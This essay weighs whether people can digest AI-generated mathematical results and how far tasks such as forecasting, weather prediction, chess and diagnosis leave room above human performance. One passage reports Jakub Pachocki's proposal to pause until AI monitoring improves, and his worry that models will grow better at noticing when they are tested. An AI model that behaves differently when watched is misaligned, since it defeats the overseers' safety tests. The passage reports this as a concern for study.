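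Other people also have to be able to use a result. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki released a claimed proof, more than 500 pages long, of the abc conjecture, which is about the prime factors of three numbers when two of them add up to the third. Cohn assumes for the sake of argument that the proof is valid, and notes that it has had little influence because other mathematicians can't follow it. But two number theorists said in 2018 that they had found a serious gap in the proof, which weakens the example because mathematicians may be avoiding the proof for that reason instead.

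Dwarkesh Patel gives a better example in *Terence Tao*, a 2026 interview with the mathematician. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the planets' orbits in 1543 but assumed that the orbits were circles, so his predictions were less accurate than those of Ptolemy's Earth-centred model. Kepler didn't publish the correct shape, an ellipse, until 1609. A procedure that rewarded only accurate predictions would have discarded the better theory in the meantime. Some astronomers kept Copernicus's theory partly because it explained things that Ptolemy had to add as separate assumptions, such as why planets sometimes seem to move backwards.

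### Why it might not

Steam engines improved for a century without a theory of heat. James Watt's engine of the 1770s did the same work as Newcomen's with about a quarter of the coal, half a century before Carnot published his theory of heat engines. From 1811, Cornish mines published monthly figures for how much water each engine lifted per bushel of coal. Engineers copied whatever worked, and by the 1840s the average engine lifted roughly three times as much water per bushel.

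Developers of neural networks have also used techniques without understanding why they worked. Batch normalisation, a 2015 technique that rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers, made training much faster. In 2018, researchers at MIT published experiments suggesting that its inventors' explanation was wrong, but developers kept using it. In 2020, Noam Shazeer of Google tested several changes to the transformer, the design behind most language models. He had no explanation for the ones that helped and wrote that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". Many later language models use one of these changes.

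The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes another case in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*. Gowers leads a group in Cambridge that tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by first working out how people prove them. Language models learned to prove such theorems without the group's insights.

A company can also make something that none of its staff fully understands. Noahpinion gives the example of Zeiss, which makes extraordinarily smooth mirrors for chipmaking machines. Each employee knows different tricks, many of which they couldn't put into words, and nobody knows them all.

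In all these cases, people had a quick way to measure success. A Cornish engineer could see within a month whether a change had saved coal, and a developer can measure a network's errors within days or weeks. Copernicus's supporters had no such measure. Theory also made a difference once it was available. Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's theory and by 1897 had an engine that turned about 26% of its fuel's energy into work, far more than the steam engines of the time. Nearly two centuries of tinkering hadn't produced such an engine, though it might have eventually.

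### A proof too long to read

Long before language models, mathematicians had to decide what to do with a proof they couldn't read. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that every map contains at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then confirmed that none of these could occur in the smallest map needing a fifth colour, so no such map exists. The calculation took about 1,200 hours, and nobody could check it all by hand.

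In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether the computer proof of the four-colour theorem gave people mathematical knowledge. He argued that the proof was not surveyable, meaning that no mathematician could go through all of it and see that it was right. In his view, anyone who accepts the theorem is trusting a kind of experiment, as an astronomer trusts a telescope, and mathematicians would have to change their idea of proof to allow for this.

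Paul Teller replied that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that proofs had long relied on calculation, and that a person who does a sum on paper also trusts a physical process. These replies seem right about knowledge. If a reliable machine has checked a theorem, people can know it is true, just as they can know the temperature from a thermometer. But the replies don't answer the complaint that the proof taught mathematicians little about why four colours are enough.

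This didn't stop people from building on the theorem. In 1993 Neil Robertson, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas used it to prove one case of Hadwiger's conjecture, a broader statement about colouring networks. They only needed to know that the theorem was true. A few years later they and Daniel Sanders published a simpler computer proof with 633 arrangements, which also led to a faster way of colouring maps. They had to understand and rework the method of the earlier proof to do this.

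### How people handled the results of 2026

The Jacobian conjecture is about functions that move each point of a space to a new position using polynomials, which are formulas built from addition and multiplication. A number called the Jacobian determinant measures how much the function stretches or shrinks the space near each point. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* explains that if this number is the same everywhere and isn't zero, the function doesn't crush or fold the space around any point. The conjecture was that another polynomial function could always undo such a function.

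In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 helped Levent Alpöge find a function in three dimensions that has no inverse. It sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so the result doesn't show which point it came from. Checking this takes only school arithmetic. For example, the third coordinate of the result is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, and for the second point this is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, gives a computer-checked version.

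It was harder to see why such a function should exist. Tao (2026) wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the formula looked like a "massive miracle". As many as 1,329 terms had to cancel exactly, but each of the function's three formulas has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Someone soon found a geometric explanation, and the day after the announcement Tao posted a simpler version of it, having used AI to understand the result. A few of its steps are still surprising. Two weeks later, Tao described a post about a counterexample to another conjecture as only "a partial digestion". That conjecture concerns whether shifted copies of a signal can cancel out.

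Human understanding contributed more to another result, about the speed of algorithms. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The obvious method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and for decades researchers suspected that nobody could reduce the exponent. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network, and its exponent seemed stuck at 3. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduced the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995 with an algorithm that Claude discovered.

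The improvement has no practical use yet. For a million numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.01, so the new method would save about 1% of the steps even if each step took no longer than before. Halving the number of steps would require a list of about 10^376 numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The idea behind the new algorithm is more useful. Multiplying a tall, thin table of numbers by a short, wide one produces a huge table, and fast methods normally calculate every entry, even when only some are needed. The algorithm adapts a method Don Coppersmith published in 1982 to skip calculations that only affect unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed.

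Claude's algorithm affected many problems at once because researchers had spent decades finding reductions, which are ways of turning one problem into another. They had mostly used these as evidence that problems were hard. If a fast method for problem B would also solve problem A quickly, and nobody can solve A quickly, then B is probably hard too. Once Claude found a fast method for the problem that the others reduce to, the same reductions produced faster methods for the others. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified the algorithm, strengthened it and worked out more of its consequences.

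This supports the view that people who understand a result can get more out of it. It doesn't show that AI needed them, since Claude verified the main results in Lean and might have done the follow-up work if asked. In another case, AI generated a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős about points one unit apart. According to The Indian Express' *When machines do math*, nine outside mathematicians checked it and wrote it up, and Will Sawin of Princeton then improved it.

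People may not have time to do this for every result. Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI produced its 722 papers by giving one model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that each solution took three hours of compute on average. In November, Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, which is about the difficulty of certain calculations. Anthropic said in the documentation that no human mathematician had checked the proof, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. A computer had checked it, so it could still serve as a step in later proofs.

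People also chose most of these problems, but they may not always need to. In a Fields Medal lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, the speaker predicted that AI would soon be superhuman at proposing conjectures and definitions as well as proofs (Plus Magazine). In October the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo told AFP that AI seemed to be taking over solving problems and leaving people to verify and explain, "until next year, when AI progresses further" (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard).

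### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that companies are harming mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks. They see solving a problem as only a means of reaching understanding. One of them, Hugo Duminil-Copin, says that being dropped on the summit of Everest is very different from climbing it (Hindustan Times, *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*). In the past, a solution usually came with new ideas, which other people then discussed, simplified and put in textbooks. The medallists fear that a large number of AI proofs will interrupt this process and leave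 young mathematicians without the problems they would have learned from.

More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September, but Gowers, who also holds the medal, had not. He agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but rejects the idea that understanding is the one proper goal. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, others treat understanding as a means of solving problems, and Gowers thinks the field has benefited from having both.

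In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind objects that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully understood, so using a machine's verified proofs is nothing new. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but points out that universities have long rewarded people for producing papers. Doğan thinks it would be strange to blame machines for becoming good at what universities chose to reward.

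Part of this disagreement is about what counts as progress. A million proofs that nobody reads do little to help people understand mathematics, though one of them might be enough to make a faster algorithm. But the medallists also predict that fewer people will learn to ask good questions, which could slow even research that aims only at useful answers. Their prediction is plausible, though it is too early to test and would matter less if AI learned to ask the questions. *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* reports that Tao and others want universities to respond by changing how they train mathematicians, including with tougher oral exams.

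### Learning from Go and chess programs

People have had longer to learn from superhuman AI in board games. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analyzes more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. If these were 49% and 52%, the player had given up three percentage points.

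The quality of professional Go had changed little for decades, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and those moves were better than earlier novelties. Memorised openings account for some of the improvement, but moves that differed from the program's choice also got better and contributed about 60% of the total. From 2017 players could study with Leela Zero, a free program that would rate any move they tried, which probably taught them more than AlphaGo's published games could.

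In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to understanding than playing better moves. They studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, and looked for patterns in its internal numbers that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples.

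Four top grandmasters then tried chess puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions to more of them without any verbal explanation of the ideas, and tried a fresh set. All four scored 6 to 42 percentage points higher on the fresh set. Each grandmaster had only 12 or 16 puzzles per stage, so the smallest improvement was one extra puzzle, and some of the gains may have come from getting used to the format. The researchers had also picked ideas that were likely to be teachable, so the study shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas but doesn't show what share of them.

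People can also use AI to find a superhuman program's faults. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games by exploiting a weakness that another program had found. He played without a computer's help. Professional players had used such programs for years without noticing the weakness.

Go and chess are favourable cases for learning from AI, because the rules never change and a student can have a program evaluate as many positions as necessary. Even so, the best players are still far weaker than the best programs.

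### Are some ideas closed to human minds?

Better explanations and more teachers would help if people are slow to understand AI's results only because they lack time, but not if the human mind can't grasp some ideas at all. The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that such ideas exist. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that theory. A monkey will never understand electrons, and McGinn saw no reason to exempt human brains, which also evolved, from such limits. He thought the link between the brain and consciousness was probably beyond us.

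Daniel Dennett replied that the monkey doesn't understand the question about electrons either. People can ask how the brain produces consciousness, and language lets them break the question into parts and build new concepts for the answer. This weakens the comparison with monkeys, but it doesn't prove that people can understand the answer to every question they can ask.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view from McGinn. A simple computer can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch argues that people are universal in a similar way, so they can understand anything that can be explained. On this view, AI might think faster and remember more than people, but it could never have an idea that was permanently beyond them.

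But a person can follow every step of a calculation without understanding it. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers performs about 200 billion operations to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. Someone doing one operation a second with a pencil would need more than 6,000 years to produce that token, and wouldn't understand the model any better at the end. Deutsch could reply that a good explanation would be much shorter than the calculation. That is often true, but nobody has shown that every useful calculation has a short explanation. An idea that takes a thousand years to learn would also hold up research just as much as one that people could never learn.

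Noah Smith suggests in Noahpinion that some parts of nature may follow "cloud laws", regularities that are too complicated for a person to grasp or pass on but that AI could still use. Linguists spent decades looking for simple laws of human communication with little success, and then language models learned to write fluently without them. Smith thinks economics or turbulent air might work the same way, in which case AI could open up areas of science that people have never been able to enter.

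People can't easily tell when a law that nobody understands will stop working. In 2008 Google began estimating flu cases from patterns in people's searches. The estimates were good at first, but in the winter of 2012–13 they were more than double the official figure for doctor visits. Flu had never been the only reason for those searches, and people's reasons for searching had changed. Researchers can guard against this by testing a law under new conditions. A cloud law about turbulent air, which an engineer can test in a wind tunnel every day, should therefore be easier to rely on than one about national economies.

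### Slowing down on purpose

People could also choose to hold AI back until they understand it better. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed this in the post that published the company's loss figures. According to The Free Press Journal, he wants developers to agree on limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, that they won't cross until their ability to monitor AI reaches a definite milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. Once developers reach the milestone, they could move on to the next limit.

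Pachocki expects current safety tests to get less reliable as models become better at noticing when someone is testing them. AI might produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. AI will help with monitoring too, but Pachocki doubts it will improve monitoring fast enough to keep up with those advances.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written two essays on "pacing the frontier". In a discussion of the second, Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that a general pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Amodei instead wants laws that require developers to test their models, submit their risk reports to independent auditors and let outside evaluators work inside their companies. He has also promised that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain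 how the company would know it had reached that point, or whether a pause would be desirable if every country joined.

The companies have agreed to much less than Pachocki proposed. Mowshowitz reports that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, AI companies promised in an accord with the White House to establish standards and best practices for safety. Anthropic and then OpenAI also promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, but Mowshowitz says the evaluators have received less, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

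Altman hopes developers will agree on common limits, but they haven't settled on a number or even on what to measure. Kaplan's objection to pretraining loss is important because a limit on that loss would have done little to slow OpenAI between 2023 and late 2025, when its models improved while their loss hardly changed.

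## How far above human performance do tasks leave room to go?

AI could also stop getting better at a job because people already do it about as well as it can be done. François Chollet made a sweeping version of this argument in March 2026, in the posts comparing raising intelligence to making a ball rounder. Noahpinion quotes him as calling intelligence a "conversion ratio" with a best possible value. Towell explains in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that this ratio is how efficiently a mind turns experience into ideas that work in new situations. If clever people are already near the best possible ratio, no machine can have a much better one. A machine could still be faster and remember more, but Chollet thinks people can get most of those advantages from tools such as notebooks and computers.

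Towell replies that a notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still think about only seven or so at once. Biologists with supercomputers spent decades failing to predict how proteins fold, and then DeepMind's AlphaFold did it by handling thousands of interactions together. But people built AlphaFold, so Chollet could count it as one more tool. A bigger problem for Chollet is that researchers can't measure how far people are from the theoretical optimum, because that optimum, a procedure called Solomonoff induction, is impossible to compute.

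Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view that chess is a rare exception is easier to test. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes limits of computation from limits of knowledge and limits intrinsic to the task. More computing helps only with the first. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes two predictions that Narayanan and Kapoor base on this view. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

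### Errors that skill can't remove

Forecasters often measure their errors with the Brier score, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines as the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

If an event has a true probability *p* and the forecaster gives it a probability *q*, the squared error is (1 − q)² when the event happens and q² when it doesn't. On average, that comes to

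p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

With *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.6, the expected error is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. The forecaster was off by ten percentage points, but a perfect forecaster would remove only the 0.01, because the other 0.21 is irreducible. If most political questions are like this, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that there is little left to gain.

But *p* depends on what the forecaster can find out. Suppose there are 100 elections in which, as far as any pollster can tell, the favourite has a 70% chance of winning. A better-informed forecaster notices that half of the favourites have badly run campaigns, and correctly gives those a 50% chance and the others 90%. The average error falls from 0.21 to 0.17, the average of 0.25 for the first group and 0.09 for the second. So the 0.21 was irreducible only for people who didn't know about the campaigns. We can't calculate how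 much more there is to notice, and can only find out by having better forecasters try.

Some systems limit forecasts in another way. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. If they double every *d* days, a forecast stays useful for

d × log₂(L/e)

days, where *e* is the error at the start and *L* is the largest error the user can tolerate. If errors double every two days, measuring twice as precisely buys two more days. Measuring a thousand times as precisely buys about 20. Diminishing returns are severe here, and a cleverer forecaster with the same measurements can't avoid them once the forecasting model is right.

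### Weather

The real atmosphere may be harder to predict than that formula suggests. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small eddies double much faster than errors in large storms, so each improvement in detail extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first improvement adds seven days and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total can never exceed 14 days.

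Meteorologists have long put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks. WeatherNation's *Predictability Limit* reports a Penn State-led study that reached the same figure. Reliable forecasts at the time extended nine or ten days ahead, and the researchers thought new technology could add another four or five days over the coming decades.

AI has already made some of the possible improvements in weather forecasting. DeepMind's GraphCast, which learned from about four decades of weather records, beat the leading conventional system on about 90% of the measures in its 2023 test. A newer DeepMind model's three-day hurricane forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026).

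The two-week limit is now in doubt. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast forecasts for 2020 to make the forecasts match the weather that followed. This cut the error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days. Nobody can yet use this method to predict future weather, because it requires data on the later weather. But if the right starting conditions exist, we might be able to find them with better measurements.

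The adjustments change a vast number of values, so they could be cancelling out GraphCast's own faults instead of correcting mistakes about the atmosphere. When the researchers gave the same starting conditions to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at only 21%, on day four. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, then left the starting conditions alone and made small changes to GraphCast itself. This improved the forecasts about as much, so a better forecast doesn't show whether the starting conditions or the model was wrong. In a third experiment, they accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it helped both models. The gap between the two models' improvements shrank from 64% to 10%, which suggests that these corrections had more to do with the real atmosphere.

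An estimate based on energy puts the outer limit of weather prediction far beyond two weeks. The atmosphere constantly absorbs sunlight, whose photons have unpredictable properties. Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth argue that all information about today's weather is gone once incoming sunlight has replaced all the energy in the air. Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* gives their result as 129 days, plus or minus 7. This is an upper bound, so the practical limit could still be two weeks.

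Even with supercomputers, weather forecasters had therefore not reached the ceiling. How much more they can improve depends on whether the ceiling is closer to two weeks or four months.

### Chess and Go

Neither game involves chance or hidden information, so *p* in the formula for squared error is always 0 or 1 for a position with perfect play from both sides. The irreducible error is therefore zero, and every mistake comes from a lack of skill.

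In the early 1980s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs measured how much extra computing improved chess play by having versions of his chess machine, Belle, play each other. Each version looked one half-move (a move by one player) further ahead than the last. The final column below assumes that each extra half-move required about six times as much computing.

| Half-moves searched | Rating | Gain over the row above | Gain per doubling of compute |
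|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,235 | – | – |
| 5 | 1,570 | 335 | about 130 |
| 6 | 1,826 | 256 | about 99 |
| 7 | 2,031 | 205 | about 79 |
| 8 | 2,208 | 177 | about 68 |
| 9 | 2,328 | 120 | about 46 |

Faster chips and better programs took chess machines far past the best humans, though in 1982 this table might have suggested that they would level off near human level. Magnus Carlsen's record human rating is 2,882, and the best programs now rate above 3,600 on computer lists, though the two scales don't match exactly. Returns on compute had started to diminish more than a thousand points below the level that programs eventually reached.

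In chess, the remaining room for improvement is hard to measure because strong programs draw so often. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 155 times, lost 6 times and drew 839. With so many draws, its overall score was 57%, which corresponds to a rating advantage of only about 52 points. Most experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw. If so, even a perfect player would score little more than 50% against a program that almost never makes a losing mistake. Organisers of computer tournaments now start many games from positions that favour one side, to reduce the number of draws.

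Chess handicaps give a better idea of how far people were from the ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* recounts that when a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn head start for the champion would have made the match even. Now it would take about 2.4 pawns. Rounded up to three, that is about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. Programs are taking somewhat longer to gain the third pawn than they took to gain the first two, so they may be getting close to the ceiling, but nobody knows where it is.

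Go players also use handicaps, which are extra stones placed on the board at the start. Before strong programs existed, top professionals commonly guessed that they would need about three or four stones against a perfect player. In January 2018 the Chinese program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, a two-stone handicap and still won. If the old guess was about right, programs had closed at least half the gap between top professionals and perfect play. Mathematicians have solved Go only on tiny boards, so nobody can check the guess for the full-size board. The weakness that let Kellin Pelrine beat a leading program suggests that programs could still improve quite a lot in unusual positions.

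### World events

People were clearly far from the ceiling in both games, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already granted that chess was an exception. Forecasting world events is a fairer test because they chose it themselves. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of the best AI programs with a team of professional human forecasters. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well.

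| Period | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the last gap is far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals beat every AI program, though people took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

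Results in other contests are similar. An AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One man in Texas built the winning program in under 150 hours. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are now close to the best people on political questions, though a year earlier he had argued that they couldn't compete. He works with Preseen, which makes one of the programs.

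A third comparison, in forecasting, is more disputed. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this estimate and adds that the superforecasters had mostly worked alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but both objections are fair.

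The AI systems may also be copying forecasts rather than making their own. For some questions, ForecastBench shows them the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters that the benchmark had tested by August. Of those with enough results, 442 did worse than copying the price would have done, and none, including the superforecasters, beat it by more than luck could explain. This weakens the claim of parity, but it also gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, because a price that neither people nor machines can beat may be close to the limit of forecasting accuracy.

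*Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (Good Judgment, 2026) reports that human forecasters predicted 16 races more accurately than the prediction market Polymarket, with a Brier score of 0.086 compared with 0.101 (lower is better). These figures assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided, but the forecasters would have led either way. Iowa accounts for about two fifths of the difference, because the forecasters gave the eventual winner a 52% chance and the market gave 43%. The comparison included no AI system, and 16 races are too few to support a firm conclusion.

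By late 2026 AI had roughly matched the best people at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still stood, since it allows AI to match people. *AI is Not Normal Technology* treats their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be, and compares them with earlier doubts about chess computers. That is premature, at least for forecasting, because we would expect AI to improve quickly up to the human level whether or not there is a ceiling there.

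### How much room is left in forecasting?

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks forecasting leaves little room for improvement. The study found that markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on American football and 6% on cinema takings. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues try to make their games unpredictable, since few people would watch if the result were obvious. They cap salaries and give weak teams first choice of new players. On football, the markets' Brier score was only 0.04 better than guessing 50% every time. Metaculus's professional forecasters beat the same guess by 0.13 on their questions, which are mostly about geopolitics.

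Alexander then makes three rough guesses at how much better than people the best possible AI could be. Each is for questions that a good prediction market puts at 50%. The last column below gives the guesses as Brier scores, assuming the AI's probabilities are accurate on average.

| If the gain over the best people is as large as... | Average probability given to what happens | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
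| No gain | 50% | 0.25 |
| The markets' gain over simple models | 54% | 0.23 |
| The best human team's gain over ordinary superforecasters | 56% | 0.22 |
| Three pawns in chess | 62% | 0.19 |

Even in the last row, most of the error remains. Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70%. He admits that his calculations are crude and relied partly on AI, and they don't establish a ceiling. But these guesses show how both camps could be right. AI could be much better than any human forecaster, by the standards of human forecasters, and still be unsure about most elections.

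The room above human performance may also differ between kinds of question. The Metaculus Cup covers only a few months, and people may still be better than AI at forecasting several years ahead. Governments often want to know what would happen if they adopted a policy, and about a year ago AI was noticeably worse at such conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts think AI is still worse at them than top superforecasters. If they are right, AI's record on these questions can't yet show how far above human performance the ceiling is.

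### Diagnosis

Doctors perform well below the best possible level, at least on hard cases. Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a study the company published in *Science* in October 2026. Its AI system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who could use reference materials, 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

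The comparison probably exaggerates the gap between AI and medicine as a whole, because a generalist can refer a baffling patient to a specialist, and a hospital can consult several. Journals also tend to publish cases that somebody eventually solved, so the evidence needed to solve them usually exists, which may not be true in ordinary practice. If two diseases are equally likely in a tenth of patients and no available test can separate them, even a perfect diagnostician will be right 95% of the time at best. Raising that limit would require new evidence, such as a better blood test, rather than better reasoning.

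Still, these cases suggest that people are not near the limit of what the evidence allows. The physicians missed about two thirds of the hardest diagnoses, and the AI's result shows that most of those could have been made.

### Small edges, speed and copies

Even where people are near the ceiling, a small advantage can decide a contest. In the 100-metre final at the 2024 Olympics, 0.12 seconds separated first place from last. A gambler who wins 54% of even-money bets has a small edge on each one, but after 100 independent bets their chance of being ahead is about 76%, and after 1,000 it is over 99%.

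AI can make many more bets than a person. According to Hindustan Times, one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Alexander thinks diligence mattered as much as accuracy, because the program could study hundreds of markets a week. The developer didn't expect to repeat it, since the program had already taken most of the easy money and other people's programs had begun to compete. The number of mistakes in the market's prices limited how much the program could earn by working faster.

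Speed also makes good judgement affordable. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. A charity that could never have hired a team of forecasters could get a forecast for every project it is considering. GraphCast produces a ten-day weather forecast in under a minute on a single specialised chip, so a weather centre can run it many times with slightly different starting conditions and count how many runs show a storm hitting the coast.

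Software can also learn to forecast by practicing on past events, which people can't do once they know the outcomes. A developer can give a program only the information available on some past date, ask it to predict what came next, such as who won an election, then change its instructions and try again.

In Noahpinion, Noah Smith argues that running more copies of AI could by itself bring large economic gains. The number of human minds depends on the birth rate, but a company can run more AI by building another data centre. However, each extra copy working on the same problem helps less. Smith also expects AI to learn the many small tricks that make a factory efficient, such as those China's rare-earth refiners built up over four decades. With enough sensors in a new plant, AI could suggest small changes, measure the results and keep the changes that work. This would require handling a lot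 of data, but perhaps no more intelligence than people have.

Other inputs can still run short. Gautam Mukunda, a leadership scholar at Yale, notes in News India Times that the Los Alamos laboratory employed some of the best physicists alive but accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. Mukunda also cites Dario Amodei's remark that particle physicists have plenty of theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them. A million copies of the best physicist would face the same shortage of data.

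### The physical limits of computing

If more thinking does help with a task, the laws of physics limit how much thinking a given amount of energy can buy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer has to release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases one bit of information. The minimum is

k × T × ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

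Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10^15 low-precision calculations a second on 700 watts, so each one takes about 7 × 10^−13 joules. That is roughly 240 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. But a single calculation involves many bits, and if it has to erase about a thousand of them, the gap is a factor of 240,000. Newer chips are a few times more energy-efficient than the H100, which closes only a small part of that gap.

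Engineers would probably need something other than today's transistors to reach Landauer's minimum energy use. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho et al., 2023) estimates that conventional chips could become about 200 times more efficient before they reach their own limit. Landauer's minimum applies only when a computer erases information, so a reversible computer, which can run every step backwards, could in principle use even less energy, but nobody has built a practical one.

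In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that quantum mechanics limits one kilogram of matter to about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, which is more than 10^35 times what the H100 can do. A computer at that limit would have to turn all its mass into energy and run at about a billion degrees, so the figure is of little use for engineering.

The human brain is a more practical comparison. It runs on about 20 watts, and many estimates of its computing power fall within a factor of a hundred of 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly the speed of one H100 chip. On that middle estimate, the brain is 35 times as energy-efficient as the chip. But signals travel much faster in a computer. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 120 metres a second, and light is 2.5 million times as fast. A signal at the speed of light would cross a 300-metre data centre in a millionth of a second, while a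 neuron's firings are rarely less than a few thousandths of a second apart.

Hardware therefore has a lot of room to improve, but some tasks would benefit little from it. Halving the distance between the points in a conventional weather model takes roughly 8 to 16 times as much calculation, because the model needs more points and shorter time steps. Chips 240,000 times as efficient would allow only four to six halvings with the same energy. They would not reduce the expected error of 0.21 in a forecast of an event whose true chance is 70%.

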